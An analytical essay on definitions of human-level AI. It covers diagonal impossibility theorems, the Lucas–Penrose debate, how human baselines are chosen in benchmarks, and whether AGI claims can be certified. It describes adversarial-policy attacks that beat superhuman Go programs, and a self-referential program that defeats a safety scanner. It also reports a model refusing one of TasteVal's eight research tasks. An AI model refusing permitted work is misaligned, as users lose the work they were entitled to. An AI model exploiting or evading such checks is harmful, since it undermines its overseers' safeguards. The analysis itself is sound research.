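Panigrahy and Sharan then turn the program's states into points in a network and ask whether one point can be reached from another. Their general theorem, that no accurate, trusted system is human-level at this task, is true only if the system has a time limit, as it does in their more detailed theorem. Without one, a system could explore the whole finite network and solve every instance correctly, so it would be accurate and people could trust it. The network result is therefore about how long a system needs, unlike the result about R, which holds however long A runs.

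The last extension covers other facts about what programs do. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can always tell which do. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a matching result for accurate, trusted systems. Their result requires that A always finishes and that running A doesn't by itself settle whether a program behaves that way.

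Suppose a company uses a scanner to find programs that delete customers' files. Someone writes a program that runs the scanner on its own code, deletes the files if the scanner labels it "harmless", and otherwise does nothing. An accurate scanner can't label the program "harmless", because the program would then delete the files. The program therefore never deletes anything, so it is harmless even though the scanner can't label it that way. If the company runs only programs that the scanner labels "harmless", all it loses here is a program that does nothing useful.

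### Systems that only have to be calibrated

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a theorem about systems that may sometimes be wrong. They call a system calibrated if how often it gives an answer roughly matches how likely that answer is to be true. If A answers "halts" for a program with probability p, and p is above zero, the program's chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies separately to the answer "does not halt". If A always abstains on a program, it meets the condition for that program.

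They then build a program that runs A on the program itself many times and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. The program loops forever if A answers "halts" more often, and stops if the coin lands heads more often. If the two rates differ, the comparison is wrong about which is higher at most 1% of the time. If A answers "halts" exactly half the time, the comparison has at most a 10% chance of ever finishing.

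| How often A answers "halts" | Program's chance of halting | Chance the condition allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | At most 1% | 55% to 100% |
| 50% | At most 10% | 25% to 75% |
| 20% | At least 99% | 0% to 45% |
| Never | At least 99% | Any |

A breaks the condition in the first three rows, and also for every other value of p above zero. So a calibrated A that always finishes can never answer "halts", even though the program halts at least 99% of the time.

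Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain, but that doesn't follow. A could answer "does not halt" a quarter of the time and abstain otherwise. The condition would then require the program's chance of not halting to be between 0% and 50%, which it is, since the actual chance is at most 1%. Under a tighter band of ±0.05, A could still answer "does not halt" up to about 6% of the time. The main result still holds, because A never gives the right answer in either case.

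They describe calibration as a relaxed form of accuracy, but a randomised system can be accurate without being calibrated. Suppose a program certainly halts, and A answers "halts" in 1% of its runs and abstains in the rest. A is never wrong, so it is accurate. But the calibration condition allows the program at most a 26% chance of halting, so A is not calibrated.

Their condition is also stricter than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is measured over many days, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be close on every program. A system could have an excellent record over a million programs and still violate their condition on this one, so the theorem doesn't show that a system with a good average record has to abstain.

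### What trust adds to the proof

Without trust, a person can prove only that if A is accurate, then R is well-behaved. A may be able to prove this too, since the argument is short. A person who assumes that A is accurate can then conclude that R is well-behaved. A can't give that answer, because no accurate system can give it about its own R.

The person therefore has a premise that A can't use in the same way, but another machine could. If a programmer gives a second system, B, the premise that A is accurate, B can prove that R is well-behaved just as the person did. The theorem shows a gap between a system and any person or machine that relies on it from outside.

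How convincing the human proof is depends on how reasonable it is to assume that A is accurate. Trust in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense means assuming this, without necessarily knowing it. If people could assume anything that happened to be true, they could "prove" that any halting program halts by assuming that it does, and hardly any system could be human-level. Assuming that A is accurate is more reasonable, because people who use a verifier normally rely on its answers, but it is still a strong assumption because it covers infinitely many programs.

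Testing can't establish that A never makes mistakes. If A makes no mistakes on 10,000 programs chosen at random, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such programs is below about 0.03%. That may be good enough for most purposes, but the proof about R requires A to make no mistakes at all. If A wrongly passes even one program, R may run forever on that program.

The premise is most convincing when the system gives an answer only after a simple checker has confirmed a proof of it. People can then trust the system because they trust the checker and a short list of axioms. For such a system, the theorem is very close to Gödel's, and Panigrahy and Sharan describe their proof as a restatement of his.

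### Every system has its own counterexample

Every accurate, trusted system has an instance it can't solve, but no single instance is unsolvable for all such systems. If system A can't solve an instance, a second system could have the answer to that instance built in and abstain on everything else. The second system would be accurate and would solve the instance that A can't.

The second system would have its own counterexample, which A might be able to solve. A programmer could combine the two systems, but the combination would have a new counterexample, just as the successor A′ described earlier would.

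People would face the same difficulty if a program could consult them as easily as G consults A. Such a program could ask Ann whether it is well-behaved, loop forever if she says yes, and halt otherwise. If Ann never gives a false answer, she can't say yes. Bo, who trusts her, can prove that the program halts. The definition counts anything that any person can prove, so Ann does not qualify as a human-level reasoner.

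Ann may understand the situation fully. She can see that the program will stop if she says "don't know", but she can't give the correct verdict without making it false. So failing to give the right answer in a case like this doesn't show that Ann or a machine lacks insight.

The theorem doesn't literally apply to Ann, because it requires A to be a program. A real program could send her a message and wait for a reply, but she might answer differently on different days, so whether the program always halts might have no fixed answer. If a computer could simulate Ann exactly, the proof would apply to the simulation.

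### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas had drawn a much bolder conclusion from Gödel's theorem in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), arguing that it proves minds can't be machines. Any machine that does arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system. For that system, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system is consistent, it can't prove the formula, so the formula is true. Lucas thought a person can see that the formula is true and the machine can't. A programmer can add the formula to the machine's axioms, but the new machine will have another such formula.

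Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to say it is some particular machine, and one difference between the mind and that machine is enough to rule it out.

That is a fair answer about the order of the quantifiers, but the person still has to know that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that people can generally prove only that the formula is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too.

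In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003), which he first read at a conference in 1990, Lucas answered that the person can rely on "the word of the mechanist". Anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be willing to vouch that it is consistent, and the person can use that as a premise. Panigrahy and Sharan use trust in much the same way, but they draw a narrower conclusion. They say explicitly that they aim to separate human reasoning only from accurate systems that someone trusts, not from every AI system.

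In a 1962 reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, C. H. Whiteley compared Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", though he didn't claim that minds are machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains his best-known counterexample, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so. Lucas is in the same position as Ann, and nobody would conclude that he has a weaker kind of mind than his neighbours.

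Penrose's 1994 version of the argument tries to do without another person's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. Adding the statement "I am F" gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
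4. F′ can't prove that sentence. But F′ contains only F and my assumption that I am F, so it should be able to prove whatever I can see.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the second step is the weakest, and argues that believing we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points to the mistakes real mathematicians have made. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it until 1890. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as unassailably true. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, though, a system that published Kempe's proof as correct would be inaccurate even if it later withdrew the proof.

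In *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Raatikainen thinks the important question is whether people can always tell that a given formal theory is consistent, not whether people are consistent themselves. Anyone who could always do this could also settle many famous open problems in mathematics, and there is no reason to believe that people have this ability. They can be almost certain that simple arithmetic is consistent, but much less certain about the strongest theories of infinite sets.

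Raatikainen also suggests that some consistent theory might prove everything people could ever prove, yet be so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was consistent. If everything the theory proved was also true, a system based on it could be accurate and human-level, though nobody would have good grounds for trusting it. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem allows such a system, as long as nobody actually trusts it.

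Even critics of Lucas accept something close to the theorem. Raatikainen agrees that it is contradictory to hold together that the mind is equivalent to a particular formal theory, that people know this with mathematical certainty, and that they are equally certain the theory is consistent. Krajewski (2020) accepts that Gödel's theorems show that we can't prove our own consistency. But they reject the inference from these results to the claim that the mind isn't a machine.

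### Worst cases and current models

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern only the worst case. They compare their theorem to those of Gödel and Turing, which also set limits that rarely affect everyday work. They add, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may in practice encounter programs that call them.

That seems plausible, since AI systems already help to write software that uses AI. But a program that calls A isn't necessarily a counterexample. If a program calls A to check spelling and then stops, it halts whatever A outputs, provided A finishes. The difficulty arises when a program's halting depends on A's output about whether that program halts.

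In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at CSER, a centre at the University of Cambridge that studies existential risk, made a similar point about an earlier theorem. According to that theorem, no procedure can check every possible program for safety, and the researchers who proved it concluded that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. The CSER researchers replied that engineers need to check only particular programs, and can write them in ways that make checking easier. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

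This is a good reason not to give up on verification. But a single counterexample, however rare or artificial, still refutes the claim that an accurate, trusted system matches people on *every* instance. Someone who wants to keep the word "every" could narrow the range of tasks, for example to programs too short to contain any version of A. That would exclude R, along with many ordinary programs.

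Today's language models don't meet the accuracy condition, because they sometimes give a wrong answer when they could have abstained.

A model that answers 60 of 100 factual questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 4 and abstains on the other 36 is inaccurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, which allows no wrong answers. The theorem therefore doesn't limit today's language models when they answer on their own. It could apply to a system that combines one of them with a proof checker and abstains whenever the checker finds no valid proof.

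## Which humans count and how often a system may fail

Whether today's language models match people has to be tested, since Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem doesn't settle it. Testers must choose which people to compare a model with and how many failures to allow, and the same results can support opposite conclusions depending on those choices.

### What a human score depends on

Testers usually compare a model with a human baseline, the score a group of people got on the same material. These groups vary widely. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, uses three small groups with different educational backgrounds. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses a few hundred online workers, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses professionals.

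| | *AwarenessBench* | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students, 12 engineers | 424 online workers with experience of testing AI | People who work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity |
| Pay | $70 each | £15 an hour | Includes bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others |
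| Time | About five hours at most | 53 minutes on average | Recorded, because the aim is to find out how long tasks take |
| Tools | Pen and paper, calculator, dictionary or translation software | The internet and AI, but not AI alone | The same computer environment as the model, without unauthorised AI tools |

A model could easily pass against the high-school students in the first column and fail against the engineers. Twelve engineers is also a small sample. If they were chosen at random, a 95% confidence interval for the median engineer's score would run from the third-lowest score to the third-highest, which includes eight of the twelve. A model that scored anywhere in that range could be better or worse than a typical engineer.

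Participants in the second baseline could consult AI, so it measures how well people perform when AI is available. A model that scored below them might still beat every one of them working without AI.

Pay and supervision matter because people who don't try lower the human baseline. The researchers in the second study mixed in simple questions to catch inattentive workers, and excluded four people. Suppose a tenth of participants click at random on yes-or-no questions that everyone else gets right 90% of the time. The human average drops to 86%, so a model that scores 88% appears to beat people even though everyone who paid attention scored higher.

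METR's researchers kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, leaving out failures, attempts at tasks they weren't using, and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. They estimated how long a task takes by using the geometric mean of the successful times. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in an hour, one finishes in four hours, and two give up after ten. The estimate is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, even though half of the people failed. That is a sensible estimate of how long the task takes someone who can do it, but a model that matches it has matched the people who succeeded rather than the typical person who tried.

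*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers who compare a model with humans to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the test they took and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. These disclosures let readers see which humans the model was compared with, but they don't settle which comparison is best.

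### Games that people can solve and most people can't

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, has one of the largest human baselines. Players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They attended 90-minute sessions, had one attempt at each game, and were paid about $130 plus $5 for every game they solved.

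ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. This means at least two people solved each game, not that any one person solved them all. ARC Prize also removed or revised games that were too difficult, so the figure partly reflects which games it kept.

The results for the 25 public games look very different if the standard is a typical person. People made 342 attempts and succeeded in 145, or 42%. Only six of the games had a success rate above 50%. In one game, 12 of the 14 players failed, and in another, 10 of 12 did. Players had about ten minutes per game, so some might have succeeded with more time.

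The official score also depends on how many actions a player takes, because ARC Prize wants to measure how efficiently people and machines learn. ARC Prize originally compared players with the second-best human on each level. It later switched to the median of the people who completed the level, because one lucky early choice could influence the old standard too much. The median is a lower bar, but it still excludes everyone who did not complete the level.

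At the same time, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent performance. ARC Prize still describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the median on every level, but a player can now fall short on one level and make it up on others. On a simple average, for example, three levels at 115% and one at 60% come to 101%.

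When ARC-AGI-3 launched, it was a clear example of a task people could do but machines couldn't. Every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100% on the public games, dated 29 July 2026, for Tycho, a system that can build a working model of a game's rules and test it before planning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that are not public.

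ARC Prize reports that, in a run with the software that preserved its reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. So on average it did better than the people who could complete the levels, but it needed at least as many actions as the median on the other 4%. Those exceptions are weak evidence of a human advantage, because only about ten people tried a typical game and a different ten could have produced a different median.

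The software that preserves Astra's reasoning between moves seems to give the fairer comparison, because people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, so someone who counts only that result can still call ARC-AGI-3 a counterexample.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of games with fixed rules and definite goals covers very few of those skills.

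### Beating the best expert on a small panel

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared how well models and experts design AI experiments. They keep their eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. It starts with a messy pool of about 5 billion tokens of web text in nine languages. The goal is to choose the 500 million tokens that best train a small language model to predict good text.

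The expert or model taking the test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each expert or model gets 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip and 120 hours overall.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also had multipliers above 1, but their intervals include 1, so they may not be more efficient than the experts.

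Opus 5.5 had a much smaller lead in the quality of its final results. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how far each result improved on a deliberately weak solution, and Opus 5.5's improvement was 1.14 times the experts'. Its main advantage was reaching a good result with less computing.

The experts' figure comes from the best attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts in total, with at least two on each task and an average of three. The size of the panel matters because the best of a larger group is usually better. If experts are a random sample of their field, the best of n has an average percentile of

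100 × n/(n + 1).

The best of three experts is therefore at the 75th percentile on average, and the best of 24 would be at the 96th. These experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, so they may be stronger than a random sample. Even so, beating the best of three is much easier than beating the best person in the world.

| Comparator | What the result shows about Opus 5.5 |
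| --- | --- |
| A typical person | Not tested, but surely a much lower bar than an expert |
| The typical expert on the panel | Ahead on average, since this bar can't be higher than the best expert's |
| The best expert on the panel | Ahead on average |
| The best expert in the world | Unknown |
| Anyone at all, on every task | Not established |

Adding people to a panel can raise its best score but can't lower it. A system that passes against the best of three people might fail against the best of 24, but one that fails against the best of three will also fail against the best of any larger panel that includes them. The median score can rise or fall as the panel grows.

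The comparison gave the experts some advantages. The experts' figure is the best of about three attempts, while a model's is an average over six runs. Each expert first got 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field. Counting salary, an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, and Opus 5.5's cost $282. But the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. An AI did do their coding, so the models were compared with people who had one particular kind of AI help.

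A system can also outperform an expert on average while doing worse on some tasks. TasteVal combines tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 10 and 0.5 on two tasks would average √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2, even though the expert was twice as efficient on the second. Jaffe and Sherburn write that multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task.

Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data, and when they scored everyone on the other seven tasks, the multiplier was almost unchanged at 2.25. Treating it as missing makes sense if the aim is to measure skill on the tasks a model attempts. But if "every task" refers to what a system actually does, the refusal is a failure, because the experts did the task.

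Experts were still better at an important part of the work, checking whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck. It nevertheless did slightly better than the experts on average, so a system can be worse at part of a task and still match people overall.

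TasteVal's tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never worked without the score, so this doesn't show that they would have won under the same conditions. With only four tasks, the fall could also be due to chance.

### How superhuman Go programs lost

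Go programs are a more dramatic example of a system that beats people on average and fails in particular cases. The best ones have been far stronger than any professional for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering games into an unusual kind of position in which KataGo misjudged whether a large group of its own stones was safe, rather than by being better at Go in general.

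One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned the approach and beat both KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, without a computer's help during the games. Both programs examined 100,000 possibilities per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally can't beat them. The researcher also won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. In one win, the program had a head start of nine stones, a handicap a strong player might give a beginner.

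Suppose such positions come up once in 10,000 ordinary games. Losing all of those games would lower the program's average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But the program won only one of its 15 games against someone who was trying to create these positions. The earlier result about averages explains why, because an opponent who can choose the positions controls the task distribution.

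The program would probably still do better than the researcher in an ordinary tournament. But the researcher's wins refute the claim that the program handles every position at least as well as people do, since a person could see that the stones were in danger and the program couldn't detect this. The chess fortresses described earlier show the same kind of gap, but in these Go games the researcher could create the difficult position repeatedly.

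The researcher played unaided but had learned the weakness from a computer program. The wins would count under a definition that allows people any preparation, but they might not under one that compares the system with people who have had no help from machines, because it isn't clear how soon a person would have found the weakness alone.

The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024, some of the same researchers tried three kinds of defence, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs could resist the old attacks, but newly trained opponents beat programs using each of the three defences.

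These results are two to four years old, so they are better evidence about averages than about the strength of the latest Go programs. They also differ from Panigrahy and Sharan's counterexamples, which no repair can permanently remove. Go is a finite game, so a program without weaknesses is possible in principle, though researchers had not managed to build one.

### Open problems and research judgement in late 2026

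By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that no person had solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

A system that solves an open problem outperforms everyone who has tried it, including the best experts. But under an "every task" definition, the system still doesn't count as artificial general intelligence if it fails at something an ordinary adult can do.

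Proofs found by AI could make Panigrahy and Sharan's test harder for other systems, because their definition doesn't specify whether a person has to find a proof unaided. If a mathematician who has read an AI's proof counts as able to solve the problem, every system must be able to solve it too.

In August 2026, people were still better than AI models at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (a different test from TasteVal), Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

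The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time, based on the scores of people who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and no other model was clearly better than guessing.

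With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the 60% figure and about 9 for the human figure. The 17-point gap is therefore probably real, but it is less certain than those margins suggest because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs.

Baig and colleagues also found that Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

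The human score of 77% applies only to pairs of proposals that one researcher found clear-cut. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On a typical pair, one researcher's preference was a poor guide to another's, so a model would have had to do little better than chance to match a typical researcher.

TASTE also favors people, because its right answers are human opinions. It favors them less than the task "say what Ann would say" does, because it compares the model with other researchers, not with the one who supplied the answer. But a model that was better than everyone at predicting which projects would succeed could still get a low score if the researchers shared a mistaken view. Baig and colleagues found that many disagreements came from different expectations about how AI would behave, or from different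 views of what makes a project valuable. Someone would have to carry out the projects to settle the disagreements about how AI would behave.

TasteVal scores experiments by their results, and the best models scored ahead of the experts. It also gives everyone the problem and measures how well they solve it, whereas TASTE is about choosing what to work on. A model could be very good at solving problems it is given but poor at choosing them, and then it would not match people at research as a whole.

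Some of the models' mistakes on TASTE don't depend on anyone's opinion. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points, although the order can't affect which is better. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That suggests part of the human lead came from how the test presented the proposals, and that a better set-up could shrink it, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

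## Whether the property can be proved or refuted for a given system

Suppose a company claims that a particular system matches humans on every instance, and lets outsiders run the system and read its code. Whether they can prove or refute the claim depends mainly on how many instances the task range contains and whether the system has to answer within a time limit. Panigrahy and Sharan don't analyse this question, but the logical form of their definition determines the answer.

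### The logical form of the definition

The following derivation assumes that a computer can check human proofs. That requires a fixed list of axioms and rules covering every premise people may use, including any assumption that a system is accurate. It also treats every valid proof, however long, as one that some human could produce.

Panigrahy and Sharan require only that the system has some chance of solving the instance. A run that finishes uses a finite number of random bits, and any particular string of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The system therefore has a chance above zero exactly when at least one possible run ends with the right answer, and the definition becomes:

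Whenever y is a proof that a is the answer to instance x, some run of the system on x ends with a.

With a time limit, that run also has to finish within T(x) steps, where T(x) can be larger for longer questions. A computer can then check whether the condition holds for any given x, a and y, because only finitely many runs fit within the limit. One counterexample refutes the claim, but if there are infinitely many instances, no finite set of tests confirms it. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" has the same form, so checking the first billion even numbers doesn't prove it.

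Counterexamples are harder to confirm when the system makes random choices, because every possible run has to fail. If a run can use 100 random bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible runs. A language model that samples from every possible next token has some chance of producing any answer that fits within its limits, so it passes the literal test just as the random guesser does. Requiring a success rate of at least two-thirds would make failures much easier to detect, since a system that met this standard would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing 20 runs in a row.

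Without a time limit, the claim is that for every x, a and y there is a successful run of *some* length. Testers can't always observe a failure, because a system that hasn't answered after a year might answer tomorrow. They may still be able to prove that it fails, for example if its code contains only an instruction to print "don't know".

This version is exactly as hard to decide as whether a program halts on every input. Take any program P and build a system that handles the question "What is n + 1?" like this:

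1. It runs P on the input n.
2. If P halts, it gives the right answer.

People can prove the answer to every such question, so the system matches them if and only if P halts on every input. For example, if P searches for a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) larger than n, the system matches people at adding 1 if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes.

The conversion also works in reverse. For any system, a programmer can write a program that takes x, a and y, halts at once if y is not a valid proof, and otherwise tries longer and longer runs of the system until one ends with a. This program halts on every input if and only if the system meets the definition.

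Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder than the ordinary halting problem. If a program halts on one given input, anyone can confirm it by running the program until it stops. But no search procedure can confirm every case in which a program halts on all inputs, or every case in which it fails to.

If the range is a finite list of instances with known human proofs, testing can do more:

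| | Time limit | No time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finite list | Testing can settle the claim either way | Testing can confirm success, but not always failure |
| Infinitely many instances | Testing can reveal a failure, but can't confirm success | Testing can't always do either |

Even a finite list can be too long to test. Checking the earlier multiplication program on every pair of 20-digit numbers would take more than 10²³ years at a billion tests a second, so a proof is the only practical way to confirm that the program multiplies them all correctly.

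### Rice's theorem and certification

A proof about one program doesn't provide a method that works for all programs. Rice's theorem rules out such a method for any property of input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could always determine whether a program squares every number. Given any program P that takes no input, a programmer could write a second program that runs P and then, if P halts, returns the square of its own input. The second program squares every number if and only if P halts, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

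Rice's theorem doesn't cover every question about programs. A footnote in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which anyone can settle by running the program for seven steps.

Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can read any agent's description and always correctly decide whether the agent satisfies his axioms for AGI. The theorem applies, he argues, because satisfying the axioms depends only on an agent's behaviour and only some agents satisfy them.

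His conclusion doesn't follow, because Rice's theorem concerns all programs, including those that never finish, while his agents have to obey a budget. If the squaring program has to finish within a million steps, it can't wait longer than that for P to halt. Its behaviour then shows only whether P halts within about a million steps, which anyone can find out by running P.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, had made a related objection to the earlier theorem about containing superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine a version of ChatGPT that took a year to reply to each query. If a program has to be reasonably fast to count as intelligent, two programs could give identical answers and only the faster one would be intelligent. Intelligence would then depend on more than input–output behaviour, so Rice's theorem wouldn't apply. Majumdar avoids this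 objection by considering only agents within the budget, but that restriction also takes them outside the theorem. Fox adds that some properties the theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable, so each property outside it needs its own argument.

If a family of tasks is finite, and a computer can simulate the tasks and calculate their weights exactly, a program can decide whether an agent satisfies Majumdar's axioms. It runs the agent on every task, with every sequence of random bits the budget allows, and calculates the results. The problem is therefore decidable, though the program might take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

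With infinitely many tasks, whether a correct certifier exists depends on the kind of budget. If every task has the same limit of a million steps, an agent can read at most a million symbols and can behave in only finitely many ways. A correct certifier therefore exists, because it could look up the verdict for each behavior in a finite table, just as a table could hold the answers to a finite list of halting questions.

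If the budget grows with the size of the task, undecidability can return. Suppose we consider only the breadth axiom, which lets an agent fail a fixed share of the tasks by weight. Task n has weight 1/2ⁿ, and the tolerated share is exactly 25%. For any program P, we can build an agent that passes task 1 and fails task 2. On each later task n, the agent runs P for n steps and answers correctly only if P is still running.

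If P never halts, the agent fails exactly 25% of the tasks by weight and has breadth. If P halts, the agent fails slightly more than 25% and lacks breadth. A procedure that could certify breadth would therefore solve the halting problem.

This matters only at the borderline, though. The first ten tasks carry 99.9% of the weight, so running the agent on them gives its weighted failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points. If its failures on those tasks add up to 12.5%, it clearly passes, and at 50% it clearly doesn't. An "every task" requirement has no such margin, because a failure on task 1,000,000 counts as much as a failure on task 1.

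*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) gives properties of programs that become decidable when every program in the language finishes. For example, suppose the programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a program has the property if, for every n, one of the programs numbered 0 to n produces the same first n outputs. Program 500 automatically meets this condition from n = 500 onward, because it is itself one of the candidates. A checker therefore has to examine only values of n below 500, even though the property concerns infinitely many outputs.

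Even when no certifier can handle every system, someone may be able to prove that a particular system qualifies. Fox makes this point about Rice's theorem, and the multiplication program is an example. A certifier can also avoid wrong verdicts by accepting a system only when it finds a valid proof and otherwise abstaining.

Majumdar overlooks this when he calls recursive self-improvement "ill-posed" if an agent has to certify that it or its successor is an AGI. The CSER researchers' point about engineers applies here too, because the agent needs a proof about only one successor and can choose a design that is easy to check.

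He also claims that no sound formal theory can prove that an agent is an AGI in exactly the cases where it is one. His proof assumes that such a theory could also prove that every other agent is *not* an AGI, which isn't part of the claim. Ordinary arithmetic, for example, can prove that a program halts in exactly the cases where it does, by listing each step of the run. But it can't always prove that a program runs for ever, and the halting problem is undecidable.

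### What random tests can establish

Without a proof, people have to rely on tests. Suppose testers draw 300 instances at random and the system solves all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit after a perfect score is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so 3,000 tests would lower it to 0.1%, and 3 million tests would lower it to one in a million.

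However many random tasks a system passes, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate stays above zero, so random testing can't prove that it matches or exceeds humans on every task. The claim that it does so on at least 95% of tasks is much easier to support. Passing 59 random tasks without a failure is enough for 95% confidence in that claim.

These limits apply only to the distribution from which the testers drew the instances. Suppose one kind of instance makes up 0.1% of that distribution, and the system always fails on it. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 tests is of that kind. A person who works only on that kind of problem would then see the system fail every time, despite its perfect score.

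Majumdar has a theorem that would make testing look even weaker. Testers see an agent's results on n random tasks and have to decide whether it is an AGI, without knowing the distribution. He claims that for any rule they use, there are two distributions, one under which the agent qualifies and one under which it doesn't, such that

Pr[they say "yes" when it qualifies] + Pr[they say "no" when it doesn't] ≤ 1.

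Flipping a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so on this claim no rule beats a coin flip for every pair of distributions.

Majumdar's proof starts with a distribution under which the agent has breadth, such as one containing only tasks it passes. As in his fragility theorem, it then moves more than the tolerated share of the weight onto a task the agent fails. If the tolerated share is 5% and 6% of the weight moves, the chance that 100 random tasks all miss the failed one is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Testers who say "no" if that task turns up and "yes" otherwise are always right under the first distribution and right 99.8% of the time under the second. These two probabilities add up to 1.998, not 1 or less. The last step of the proof fails because the two distributions become easier to tell apart as the number of sampled tasks grows.

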